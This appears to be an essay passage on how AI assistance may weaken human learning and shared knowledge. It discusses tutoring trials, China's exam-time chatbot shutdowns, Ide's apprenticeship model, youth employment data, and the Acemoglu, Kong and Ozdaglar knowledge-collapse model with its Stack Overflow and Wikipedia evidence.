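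Another safeguard is to have a person check what the AI tells students. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) tested LearnLM, a Google tutoring system, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. A human tutor read each reply and could edit it before the student saw it. According to Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, this was one of two randomised trials in which AI built into live mathematics tutoring improved students' results. The tutor can stop the AI from giving an answer away, but each session still needs a tutor.

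A tutor can also be stricter than a study mode. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, built one for a five-month programming course in ten Taipei high schools. In one example, a student asks how to write code that checks whether a number is odd. The tutor asks what the student has tried, then offers a hint about remainders. When the student asks outright for the answer, the tutor repeats its question. It gives answers only after the student has made a substantial effort, and the platform blocks copying and pasting.

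In a trial by Chung and colleagues, all 770 students analysed had an AI tutor that withheld answers, so the trial can't show whether withholding them helped. It tested a feature that chose each student's next problem based on how well the student was doing. Students with that feature scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a written exam without AI than those who worked through a fixed sequence of problems. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to greater engagement. This suggests that a good tutor has to do more than withhold answers, since a student stuck on a problem that is much too hard may give up.

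### The exam-time shutdowns

China has used a much blunter limit on a much larger scale. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that 12.9 million people registered for that year's gaokao, the national university entrance exam. During the exam in June, Chinese AI companies switched off the features that answer photographed questions.

For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？*, the reporters Wu and Huo (2026) went to an exam centre in Shenzhen on the first morning of the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. Outside, they sent a picture of a practice paper to Doubao, a popular chatbot. On one phone, Doubao replied that the feature was closed to keep the exam fair and would return after each paper. On another, it rejected the picture as unsuitable. After the exam began, three rival chatbots, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek, also refused to help.

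The companies acted partly under pressure from regulators. The Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *중, 대입시험 기간 AI 문제풀이 기능도 통제* (2026) reports that they had imposed similar limits in 2025 to meet regulators' demands, and that the 2026 limits were stricter. Homework apps also imposed limits. Ordinary conversation remained available, but some users objected. *豆包、騰訊元寶…中國高考期間 多家AI平台證實禁識圖答題* (2026), from the Chinese-language World Journal, quotes students and office workers who relied on the blocked features, and parents who thought the limits excessive because exam halls already had signal blockers and metal detectors.

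These shutdowns are access limits, and the companies could restore the features within hours. They were meant to prevent cheating, and a few hours without AI does not teach students mathematics. They may protect learning indirectly, because a student who expects to sit an important exam without AI has a reason to learn to work without it. They also show that competing companies can withdraw a popular feature at the same time when a regulator wants them to. None of the main services gained customers by keeping the feature on. A year-round limit would be much harder to maintain, because it would remove explanations as well as answers, and people could run a downloaded model on their own computers.

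### When the answer is one click away

GPT Tutor protected students who practised in a classroom, on laptops set up for the experiment. At home, a student who is tired of hints can switch off study mode or open another chatbot. The students who most need the limit are probably the most likely to do this.

While preparing their experiment, Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people from using AI. The participants were paid adults who had been told the rules plainly, but in the first pilot study, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25 per cent still did, despite more explicit instructions. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check recordings of participants' screens.

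Advice on using AI well may not be enough to help beginners learn. Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments that steered learners towards working with AI rather than having it do the work. Later test scores rose in four of them, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the assistant but did not improve their exam results.

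Grades can make the limit even harder to keep. Take a student who scores as GPT Base users did in Turkey, 48 per cent above the control group in practice and 17 per cent below it in the exam. Suppose a student without AI scores the same on both, and let w be the share of the final grade that comes from practice. Using GPT Base leads to a higher grade when

1.48w + 0.83(1 − w) > 1, so w > 26 per cent

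If homework counts for more than about a quarter of the grade, a student who copies from an AI assistant gets a higher grade than one who learns more. A more accurate assistant would raise the copier's homework marks further, so copying could raise the overall grade even if homework counted for less. GPT Tutor produced higher practice scores than GPT Base only because it had the correct solutions and GPT Base was often wrong. A student who uses a study mode today may get lower homework marks than classmates who copy from an assistant that is nearly always right.

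A company that offered only a tutor would risk losing students to one that offered answers, much as an AI company that holds back risks falling behind rivals that carry on. A school can change the incentives by basing grades on work that students do in class without AI, which doesn't require controlling every chatbot. Homework then becomes practice again, and students gain nothing by copying it.

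One exam at the end of the year may come too late, because students who feel they are learning have no reason to change how they study before then. Short tests every week or two would show them sooner whether they are learning, and would give beginners the record of unaided work that experienced people already have. Few workplaces hold such tests. A junior programmer's employer usually sees only the finished code, which may look better when the programmer has learned less from writing it.

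## Can expertise still pass from older to younger workers?

If junior programmers learn little from their work, they will have little to teach the people who join after them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell fears that something similar could happen to a whole civilisation. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, or roughly ten years for everyone who has ever lived. He argues that they did this mostly because they had to, or everything would have fallen apart. He thinks that if machines hold the knowledge and do the work, that reason disappears, and learning could "decay very rapidly" unless people act to prevent it.

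This is what Russell means by enfeeblement. He told CNN (2023) that losing the incentive to learn would be "another form of catastrophe". Safe, obedient AI would not prevent it. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* (2022) that machines might even offer to stand back so that people have to exert themselves, much as a parent eventually stops tying a child's shoelaces. But effort is tiring, and people may prefer to build AI that helps a little more than is good for them.

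Russell is right that each generation starts with no knowledge, but it is less certain that people would stop learning if they didn't need to. Millions still study chess because they enjoy it, although computers play it far better. Few, however, would learn to audit accounts or find faults in a power station for fun. Even those who wanted to learn such work might have trouble finding someone to teach them.

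### Learning beside an expert

Books, videos and AI systems can preserve a lot of knowledge without a teacher. Tacit knowledge is harder to preserve, because the people who have it can't fully explain it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) gives the example of investment banking. Junior bankers fill in financial models and check documents. A senior banker decides which model suits the deal, notices problems that the standard checks miss, and changes the plan when something unexpected happens. Junior bankers learn to do this partly by seeing what the senior banker does with their work. Ide quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote that an apprentice picks up even rules "not explicitly known to the master himself".

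Working near experienced people seems to help younger workers learn. Ide cites a study of software engineers at a large American company that closed its offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers received more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and they later wrote better code.

Training takes up an expert's time, and a beginner usually can't afford to pay for it. She has no savings, and a bank won't lend against her future skill because it can't easily check what she has learned or repossess it if she doesn't repay. Instead, she does routine work for long hours and modest pay in return for the chance to learn. If a machine can do that work better, she has less to offer in exchange for training.

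### Three trainees become two

Ide, an economist at IESE Business School in Barcelona, builds a model of this exchange in which everyone is a novice for one period and an expert for the next. An expert needs N routine tasks done to produce anything. Machines do I of them, and the expert hires N − I novices to do the rest. Each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert who trained them.

Suppose there are 30 experts and 30 novices, and an expert needs three novices to produce anything. The ten best experts take all the novices, and the other 20 produce nothing. Everyone in the next generation therefore learns from one of the ten best.

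Then a machine takes over the work of one novice in each team. The ten best experts now train only 20 novices, and the other ten novices go to the experts ranked 11th to 15th. All 30 novices still have jobs, but a third of them have weaker mentors and will become weaker mentors themselves. The best expert's methods also spread more slowly. With three trainees per expert, her methods would have reached 3, 9 and then 27 people over the next three generations, but with two they reach only 2, 4 and then 8.

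Output rises at once, because machines do the task better than novices did and because five more experts can now produce. But it grows more slowly afterwards. Ide finds that in the long run output is multiplied in each generation by

(N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when exceptional skill is less rare. If θ is 0.5, output grows by 73 per cent a generation with three trainees per expert and by 41 per cent with two. For a generation of 30 years, that is a fall from about 1.8 to 1.2 per cent a year.

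In this example, output after t generations, compared with what it would have been without the new machine, is

(m/h) × (3/2)^(1 − θ) × (2/3)^(θt)

Here m/h is the machine's productivity at the task divided by the novice's. The first factor is the gain from better work, the second is the gain from the extra experts, and the third is the growing loss as good methods spread more slowly. The table gives the results for θ = 0.5.

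| Generations since the change | Machine 20% better than a novice | Machine twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% higher | 145% higher |
| 1 | 20% higher | 100% higher |
| 2 | 2% lower | 63% higher |
| 3 | 20% lower | 33% higher |
| 5 | 47% lower | 11% lower |

Output keeps growing in every case, so "lower" means only lower than it would have been without the machine. The slowdown in growth is a more useful result than the eventual loss, which takes more than four generations, or about 130 years, to appear if the machine is twice as good as a novice. The work may have changed completely by then.

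In Ide's model, novices can't keep their places with the best experts by paying for them, because those experts already pay them nothing and novices have no money to offer on top of their free labour. Real firms do pay their juniors, but the best ones turn away nearly everyone. Ide notes that the consultancy McKinsey accepts 0.6 per cent of applicants, though part of the reason is surely that it wants the most able. An expert who replaces her third trainee with a machine considers her own gain and ignores much of what that trainee would have earned and taught later. Automation can therefore leave society worse off overall, if the incomes of future generations are given enough weight.

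### When AI gives experts more trainees

The result reverses if AI saves the best experts enough time. Suppose an expert who ran one project with three trainees now needs only two per project. If she can run two projects at once, she trains four people, and her methods spread faster. To train more people than before, she needs to run more than one and a half times as many projects, so AI has to cut the time she spends supervising each one by more than a third.

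Ide shows that a senior worker gains trainees only if machines are much better than novices and also make the rest of the project quicker to supervise. If her time on each task simply adds up, she always ends up with fewer trainees, because each one takes as much of her time as before and comes with more machine work to check.

AI could also help by automating tasks that teach nothing, such as reformatting documents, which frees time without reducing what anyone learns. Having fewer trainees may also let an expert teach each one better. New technology can create work for beginners too. The spreadsheet replaced clerks' arithmetic but gave junior analysts data to tidy and formulas to check. In Ide's model, new tasks like these increase growth because the best experts then hire more novices.

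AI may also be able to teach some tacit knowledge itself. The trial in which people practised empathetic conversation with AI guidance suggests that people can learn some practical skills without an expert present. Nobody has shown the same for the judgement of a senior banker or surgeon, which takes years to develop. Ide's baseline model also leaves out new discoveries. Growth in the model comes entirely from copying the best existing experts, so it excludes any benefit from AI that helps experts invent better methods.

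Ide thinks the early evidence fits the gloomier case better, because firms seem to be hiring fewer juniors. That evidence is disputed.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

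Total employment in that age group fell by only 1.9 per cent, because growth in other occupations made up most of the loss. The gap could widen without a spike in graduate unemployment, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop still counts as employed. Firms hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them, as one would expect if machines were taking over beginners' tasks. Employment fell most where people mainly use AI to automate work, and was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist workers.

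Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared in 2025. Higher rates make firms cautious about hiring, which affects beginners first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed. Young people's employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations, and adjusting for interest rates made almost no difference. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

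Remote work is another possible cause, because beginners are harder to train at a distance. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it, using data from Lambert and Schindler, the gap shrank from 18 points to 15, so remote work may explain a little of the gap but apparently not most of it. To that extent, expertise would still be harder to pass on, but bringing people back to the office would help more than limiting AI.

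Adjusting for education changes the gap most. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halves to 9 points, and the estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no gap. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt graduates' prospects, or AI may be especially good at what people learn from books. In the second case, the adjustment hides part of AI's effect.

The timing also raises doubts about whether AI caused the gap. According to the Stanford research institute SIEPR, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022, but ChatGPT was available for only about the last month of that year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that some differences between exposed and less exposed jobs began earlier, especially around the pandemic. They also found a smaller gap in national surveys than in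 their payroll data. They don't claim that AI caused the gap. AI is a plausible cause of some of it, but nobody knows how much.

Even a perfect estimate of the jobs lost to AI would not show whether older workers are still passing on their expertise. Payroll records show a worker's age, job and pay, but not who explains her mistakes to her. One bank could hire as many juniors as ever but give them weaker mentors, or none, while another hired half as many and trained them better. Ide mentions anecdotal reports, consistent with his model, that graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

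Older research shows that a first job can matter for a long time. Ide cites evidence that economists who finish their training in a weak job market start at lower-ranked institutions and are less productive researchers for years. To learn whether AI has a similar effect, researchers would have to record who trains each new worker before and after a firm adopts AI, then test the workers' unaided judgement several years later.

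If such research did find harm, Ide suggests taxing or limiting the automation of entry-level work, or subsidising junior positions with good mentors. Subsidies seem better where officials can tell which positions provide real training. A general limit on automation would also protect tasks that teach nothing, and firms could comply by giving juniors those tasks.

### Toolmaking in Tasmania

In Ide's basic model, every novice copies their mentor perfectly, so good methods may spread slowly but never disappear. Real copying is less reliable, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in "Demography and Cultural Evolution" (2004) that this can cause a society to lose skills altogether.

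His example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish, but had stopped doing both thousands of years earlier.

In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or insight. The more people try, the more likely it is that somebody will improve on the best. With N people, average skill changes in each generation by

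−α + β(ln N + 0.58)

where α measures how much a typical copy falls short and β how much copies vary. Skill therefore grows only if

N > e^(α/β − 0.58)

If α is seven times β, a community needs about 600 people to keep a skill from declining. If the skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β, the community needs about 4,500. Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people, so on these illustrative numbers its people would have kept the easier skill and gradually lost the harder one. People on the mainland could learn from a much larger population.

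Critics doubt this account. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the risks of their environment than on the size of their population, so simpler tools may have suited Tasmania well. People may also have given up fishing because they could get more food for the same effort in other ways. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues challenged the assumption that people copy the most skilled person in the whole population, since children in hunter-gatherer societies often learn mainly from their parents. They also found little archaeological evidence that population size explains changes in technology.

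So Tasmania is weak evidence that skills are lost when there are too few skilled people to learn from. The model is still useful for specialised work, where the relevant population is the people who practise a skill. A nation of 50 million may have only a few hundred people who can do a particular job well. If AI took over most of that work, too few might remain to pass the skill on. But written records and video make copying more accurate than in ancient Tasmania, so a smaller group might be enough.

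### Uninventing nuclear weapons

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995). The designers said their work depended heavily on judgement that newcomers acquired over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing the results of tests. Documents and computer programs were not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of this judgement would die with them, and anyone who wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it. They therefore questioned the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented.

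The history of the atomic bomb gives them some support. The United States built its first one in about three years. Later countries knew it could be done, but generally took at least as long. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies inside the American project, but didn't test a bomb until 1949, four years after the Americans. But shortages of uranium and equipment also caused delays, so a lack of tacit knowledge doesn't explain all of the extra time.

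An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s showed that able scientists can work out a good deal without a master to teach them. The laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of weapons to design a bomb from published information, and within about three years they had produced a credible design. They didn't have to build it, which would have required other people's practical skills.

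A political objection may be stronger. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 2009 that in a world without nuclear weapons, many countries would be ready to rebuild them quickly in a crisis. A government preparing for such a crisis would keep training designers, or at least retain people with closely related skills. AI could also make uninvention harder, if a model trained on the designers' records preserved some of the judgement that would otherwise be lost when they died.

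The United States has since lost and recovered a smaller piece of this knowledge. In the 2000s it needed a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s, to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that few records of the process remained and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers made the material again after years of delay and tens of millions of dollars in spending.

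The Fogbank case suggests that a rich country can recover lost expertise if it notices the loss, has time, and still has skilled people in related fields. The engineers who rediscovered the process had learned chemistry and manufacturing from other people. If AI weakened training in many fields at once, there would be fewer engineers like them.

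## Could accurate AI advice shrink the knowledge a society shares?

A programmer whose software keeps crashing may spend an afternoon finding the cause. She does this mainly to get her own program working, but if she posts the solution on a public site, thousands of other people may use it. If an AI system fixes the program in a minute, she saves the afternoon, but nobody posts the solution. Shared knowledge could shrink this way even if every expert still had apprentices.

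Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model this story mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, AI that gives very accurate advice can, under some conditions, eventually leave a community with no shared knowledge, which they call knowledge collapse. The working paper is purely theoretical and has not been peer reviewed.

### Knowledge as a by-product

Everyone in the model has to estimate two numbers. The first is the same for the whole community and represents general knowledge, such as how a disease works. The second differs from person to person and represents the details of each person's own case, such as one patient's symptoms. An estimate is right if it is within one unit of the truth.

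The model measures knowledge as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. A precision of 0 means complete ignorance. C(p) is the chance that an estimate with precision p is right. It is 68 per cent when p is 1 and 95 per cent when p is 4.

X is the precision of the community's estimate of the common number, which everyone inherits free of charge. Y is the precision of one person's estimate of her own number:

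Y = s + be + τ

Here s is what she knows without trying, e is her effort, b is how much a unit of effort tells her about her own case, and τ is the accuracy of the AI's advice about that case. Her payoff is

(1 − w)C(X) + wC(X)C(Y) − e^α/α

The first term is the value of general knowledge alone, and the second is the extra value of getting both estimates right, with w setting the balance between them. Getting only her own case right has no value to her. The last term is the penalty for effort, which rises more steeply when α is larger (α must be more than 1).

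She increases her effort until a little more would cost as much as it gained:

wb × C(X) × C′(Y) = e^(α − 1)

C′(Y) is how much a little extra precision improves a person's chance of being right. Shared knowledge makes her effort more worthwhile, because she needs that knowledge to use what she learns about her own case. Accurate advice reduces the benefit of effort, since someone who is already nearly certain gains little by investigating further.

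Her effort also adds to what the community knows, but by so little that she ignores it. Shared knowledge in the next period is

X(next) = 1/(Σ² + 1/(X + λIe))

I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge each unit of effort yields, so λIe is the community's total contribution. Σ² is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date, for example because new diseases appear or software changes.

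Suppose Σ² is 0.1, X is 5 and the community contributes 5. The sum is 10, so X(next) is 1/(0.1 + 1/10), and X stays at 5. If contributions fall to 1, X drops to 3.75 in the next period and keeps falling towards 2.7.

### Better advice, then worse decisions

The table shows long-run results for one invented community, where w, b and s are all 1, Σ² is 0.1, λI is 1,000 and α is 1.5.

| Accuracy of advice (τ) | Shared knowledge (X) | General estimate right | Own-case estimate right | Payoff |
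|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 8.6 | 99.7% | 70% | 0.68 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 99% | 84% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 95% | 92% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 85% | 95% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 66% | 97% | 0.65 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 28% | 99% | 0.27 |

The payoff rises at first because people know little about their own cases and have general knowledge to spare. It peaks when τ is just under 2. Beyond that, more accurate advice helps little, while each further loss of shared knowledge does more damage. With advice of accuracy 4, people are slightly worse off in the end than they were without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the payoff has a single peak under fairly mild conditions. For some communities the peak is at zero, so any AI advice harms them in the long run.

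Everyone in the model is right to use the advice and work less. When advice of accuracy 4 first arrives, shared knowledge is still 8.6, and the payoff jumps from 0.68 to 0.97. In this example, the payoff stays above its old level for about 15 periods before dropping below it. The model doesn't define the length of a period, so this could take a few years or several centuries.

### A loss that feeds itself

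In the table, shared knowledge becomes very small but never disappears, and it would recover if the AI were withdrawn. Whether a community can recover depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. If the cost of effort e is e^α/α, the elasticity of effort is 1/(α − 1), so a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 2 per cent when α is 1.5 and about 5 per cent when α is 1.2.

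Suppose shared knowledge, X, is already scarce and then falls to a quarter. The chance of a correct general estimate is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so the reward for effort halves. The knowledge that goes out of date each period is roughly Σ²X², so it falls to a sixteenth. People can therefore keep X steady with a sixteenth of their earlier effort.

With an elasticity of 2, halving the reward cuts effort to a quarter, which is more than enough to maintain knowledge, so it recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to a thirty-second, which is too little. Knowledge then shrinks further, which lowers the reward again, and the community's knowledge falls towards zero. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which effort falls to a sixteenth.

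A community above that line can still keep some shared knowledge if it starts with enough. If α = 1.2 and the pool is a hundred times larger than in the table, X again settles at about 9 without AI. With advice of accuracy τ = 1, X settles at 2.0 as long as it starts above a tipping point of about 0.08. As the advice improves, the tipping point rises and the stable level falls, until they meet when τ is about 1.15. If the advice is any more accurate than that, shared knowledge disappears whatever its starting level, so a small improvement in the AI can cause a sudden and complete loss.

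An elasticity of 5 is high: a 10 per cent fall in the reward for effort would cut effort by 41 per cent. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the real figure, but they expect effort to be less elastic in professions such as medicine, where compulsory training sets a minimum. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call elasticity the "unmeasured linchpin" of the model and propose measuring it as firms adopt AI at different times. But they define it as the response of effort to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to the response of effort to its reward, so their measurement would not by itself show whether a profession was above the threshold.

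### Suppress the advice, then cap it

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a remedy that limits AI. For communities with an elasticity above 4, a regulator would first block all AI advice, so that people had to work things out for themselves, until shared knowledge grew back past the tipping point. The regulator would then allow advice again but permanently cap its accuracy at the level with the highest long-run payoff.

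In the model, the regulator caps accuracy by adding random noise. If the advice has accuracy τ and the noise has precision κ, the effective accuracy is

1/(1/τ + 1/κ)

Adding noise of precision 4 to advice of accuracy 4 reduces its effective accuracy to 1/(0.25 + 0.25), or 2. For the community in the table, this reduction would raise the long-run payoff from 0.65 to 0.87. Training a less accurate adviser would be a capability limit, while adding noise to a finished model's answers is closer to an access limit, because anyone with the weights could remove the noise.

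The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says in its summary that a two-phase policy is generally necessary, but the paper's claim is narrower. A community that still has plenty of shared knowledge can skip the first phase, and one with an elasticity below 4 has no tipping point to get back above. The first phase also comes too late if knowledge has fallen below the tipping point that exists even without AI.

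The proof that this policy is best uses the average payoff over an infinite future. Payoffs in any finite period don't affect that average, so the losses during a hundred-period ban on AI advice would not count. But people living through the ban could receive many wrong diagnoses that the AI would have prevented. The permanent cap has a similar drawback, since a hospital would be giving doctors worse advice than it could in order to keep medical knowledge growing for later patients.

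The regulator would also have to know where to set the cap. In the table, setting the cap at 3 instead of 2 loses only 0.06. In the second example, the best cap is about 0.7, and a cap of 1.2 would let all shared knowledge disappear. Caution therefore matters most where effort is very elastic, but nobody knows where effort is that elastic. Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that governments could enforce such a cap internationally, for much the same reasons that other limits are hard to sustain under competition. They think rules for single professions are more realistic, since some professions already regulate how people may give advice.

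Limiting how AI helps people may protect learning with fewer drawbacks than limiting its accuracy. In the Turkish school experiment, the tutor that gave hints had the correct answers, and its students did about as well in the exam as those who had no AI. The AI in the model gives only estimates, so the model does not cover help in the form of hints.

Better sharing is the other remedy, and in the model it always helps. A larger pool (I) makes each person's effort add more to shared knowledge, and people then work harder because they have more to build on. But large increases in the pool allow only small increases in safe accuracy. When α is 1.2, making the pool ten times larger raises the collapse threshold by no more than about 0.9. How people pool knowledge also matters. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a later model, in which an AI combines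 many people's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. It finds that the AI reliably improves learning only if it updates slowly enough, and that several local systems, each trained on its own subject or community, do better than one global system.

### Can people use advice they don't understand?

Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their model that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge, as when a doctor observes a patient's symptoms but doesn't understand the disease. That is reasonable if the AI only supplies details about the patient. But they also describe agents that recommend a treatment or trade shares on someone's behalf. Such agents can be useful to people who understand very little, just as a phone's directions can guide a driver through a city he knows nothing about.

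If advice had even a little value by itself, so would a person's own effort to learn about her case. She would then make some effort even if shared knowledge had vanished, and a little of what she learned would reach other people, so shared knowledge would not stay at zero. It might still settle at a tiny amount if effort were very elastic. This change therefore rules out complete collapse but not a severe decline.

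The assumption also separates accurate advice from the knowledge needed to give it. An AI system that can reliably choose a patient's treatment must contain a lot of medical knowledge. Yet in the model, advice stays equally accurate while the community's medical knowledge, including anything it could look up with a computer, falls to nothing. If real AI depends on what people publish, its advice should get worse as that knowledge declines, which would give people more reason to think for themselves. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people relearn something themselves when copying from an AI system fails, and this prevents AI from cancelling out the gains from learning.

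Public knowledge may depend less closely on private effort than the basic model assumes. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues represent a person's contribution to shared knowledge as e^β, where e is effort and β is less than 1, so someone who does half as much work contributes more than half as much. The threshold then becomes an elasticity of 4/β. If β is 0.5, the threshold is 8, and the community with an elasticity of 5 is no longer in danger of sliding to zero.

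### Knowledge that AI adds

The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge and doesn't help people share theirs. Kallel and El Louadi consider the first of these the model's most vulnerable assumption. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can now use. They also say AI can help a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report, or a programmer turn a repair into instructions for others. Such help raises λ in the model, so less effort produces more shared knowledge.

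Acemoglu and colleagues test both possibilities, first by letting the pool of shared knowledge grow as AI gets more accurate. Shared knowledge still dwindles to nothing under ever more accurate advice if each extra unit of accuracy multiplies the pool by less than about 2.7 when α is 1.5, or less than about 12 when α is 1.2. AI that greatly improved sharing could therefore avoid the loss, most easily where effort isn't very elastic (higher α).

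In another version of the model, AI contributes a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period. Shared knowledge then no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it. The size of the fixed amount matters a great deal. In the community in the table, people without AI contribute 52 in each period. If AI added 1, shared knowledge could never settle below 2.7. With advice of accuracy 4, the payoff would be about 0.89, higher than under the best cap without that addition. These numbers are illustrative, but they follow from the model's equation. When knowledge is scarce, little of it goes out of date in each period, so a small steady supply can maintain it.

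Mathematics is the clearest case of AI adding knowledge. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Acemoglu and colleagues list formal proof among the fields where AI can produce truly new work, because a program can check whether the work is correct.

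However, the model never predicted the most danger for mathematics. A theorem proved in 1900 is still true, so Σ² is close to zero, and shared knowledge can't shrink if none of it goes out of date. The model applies better to fields where facts keep changing and mistakes take a long time to appear, such as medicine or business. We can learn little about those fields from AI's mathematical results.

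AI may make shared knowledge worse where nobody can easily check its output. AI models trained on the output of earlier models can lose accuracy and variety, a process researchers call model collapse. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, show how this could also leave people worse off. In their model, people choose between doing a task themselves, using AI and not doing it at all, and the AI gets worse as its output makes up more of the data used to train later versions.

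### People who maintain knowledge for others

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone has the same motive, and nobody sets out to add to general knowledge. Hollis Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real communities include older people who do set out to add to it. She borrows the idea from anthropologists, who have argued that grandmothers helped human societies survive by providing for children when they were too old to have their own. A retired engineer who corrects a manual, for example, does it to help its future users, so she has no reason to stop when AI can solve her own problems.

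Mathematically, such people have the same effect as AI that adds a fixed amount of knowledge, so shared knowledge can no longer settle at zero. In the example above, a group that did only a fiftieth of the community's former work could sustain a good deal of shared knowledge. Robbins proposes senior posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for people who would audit AI's output and use its failures to improve standards. This approach looks more attractive than a cap, because nobody has to give up accurate advice.

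But a grandmother, like an older expert, can pass on only what she learned earlier. Today's older experts trained before AI could do their work, and their successors may have learned much less. In Ide's model, fewer novices learn from the best experts when machines take over beginners' tasks. Robbins's posts would therefore work for one generation at most unless someone also trained the next people to fill them.

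Kallel and El Louadi add that people may develop new kinds of knowledge, such as how to judge AI's answers, which a model with two fixed kinds of knowledge can't include. They also note that people feared for human memory when writing spread, and had similar worries about printing and the internet. They think this history is a reason to be cautious about the prediction but doesn't refute it, because earlier inventions mostly stored and passed on people's reasoning, whereas AI can replace it.

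### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that AI reduces public sharing comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two served Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two covered advanced mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

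Within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25 per cent relative to the other sites. The average fall over the whole period was 15 per cent. In absolute terms, weekly posts dropped from about 60,000 to 40,000. They had already been falling since 2016, when there were about 110,000 a week, but by only about 7,000 a year.

AI replaced more than the easy questions. Beginners and experts both posted less, and readers' votes on the remaining posts hardly changed. If AI had removed mainly poor posts, the average vote should have risen. Posting fell more for widely used programming languages, which ChatGPT had more material to learn from. These findings fit the model's first step, in which people who can get an answer privately stop producing one publicly.

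The data end in May 2023 and measure new contributions, not the knowledge people already share. The old answers are still on the site. If contributions in the earlier example fell permanently by 25 per cent, from 5 to 3.75, shared knowledge would settle at about 4.5 instead of 5. It would fall further only if people made less effort because they had less to build on, and the study doesn't test for that.

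The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular, fairly new articles, then compared articles that closely resembled the AI's version with articles that didn't. After ChatGPT came out, the similar articles lost about 29,000 monthly views relative to the others, measured over the six months after an article's creation. They also lost about seven monthly edits, but Lyu and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

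Even the difference in views calls for caution. Readership of the articles that resembled the AI's versions hardly changed, and the gap came mainly from the other articles gaining readers. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so those other articles probably included more about recent events, whose readership may follow a different pattern. The knowledge-collapse paper, which shares two authors with this study, cites it as showing that people read and wrote fewer articles, but the study supports the claim about reading much better than the claim about writing.

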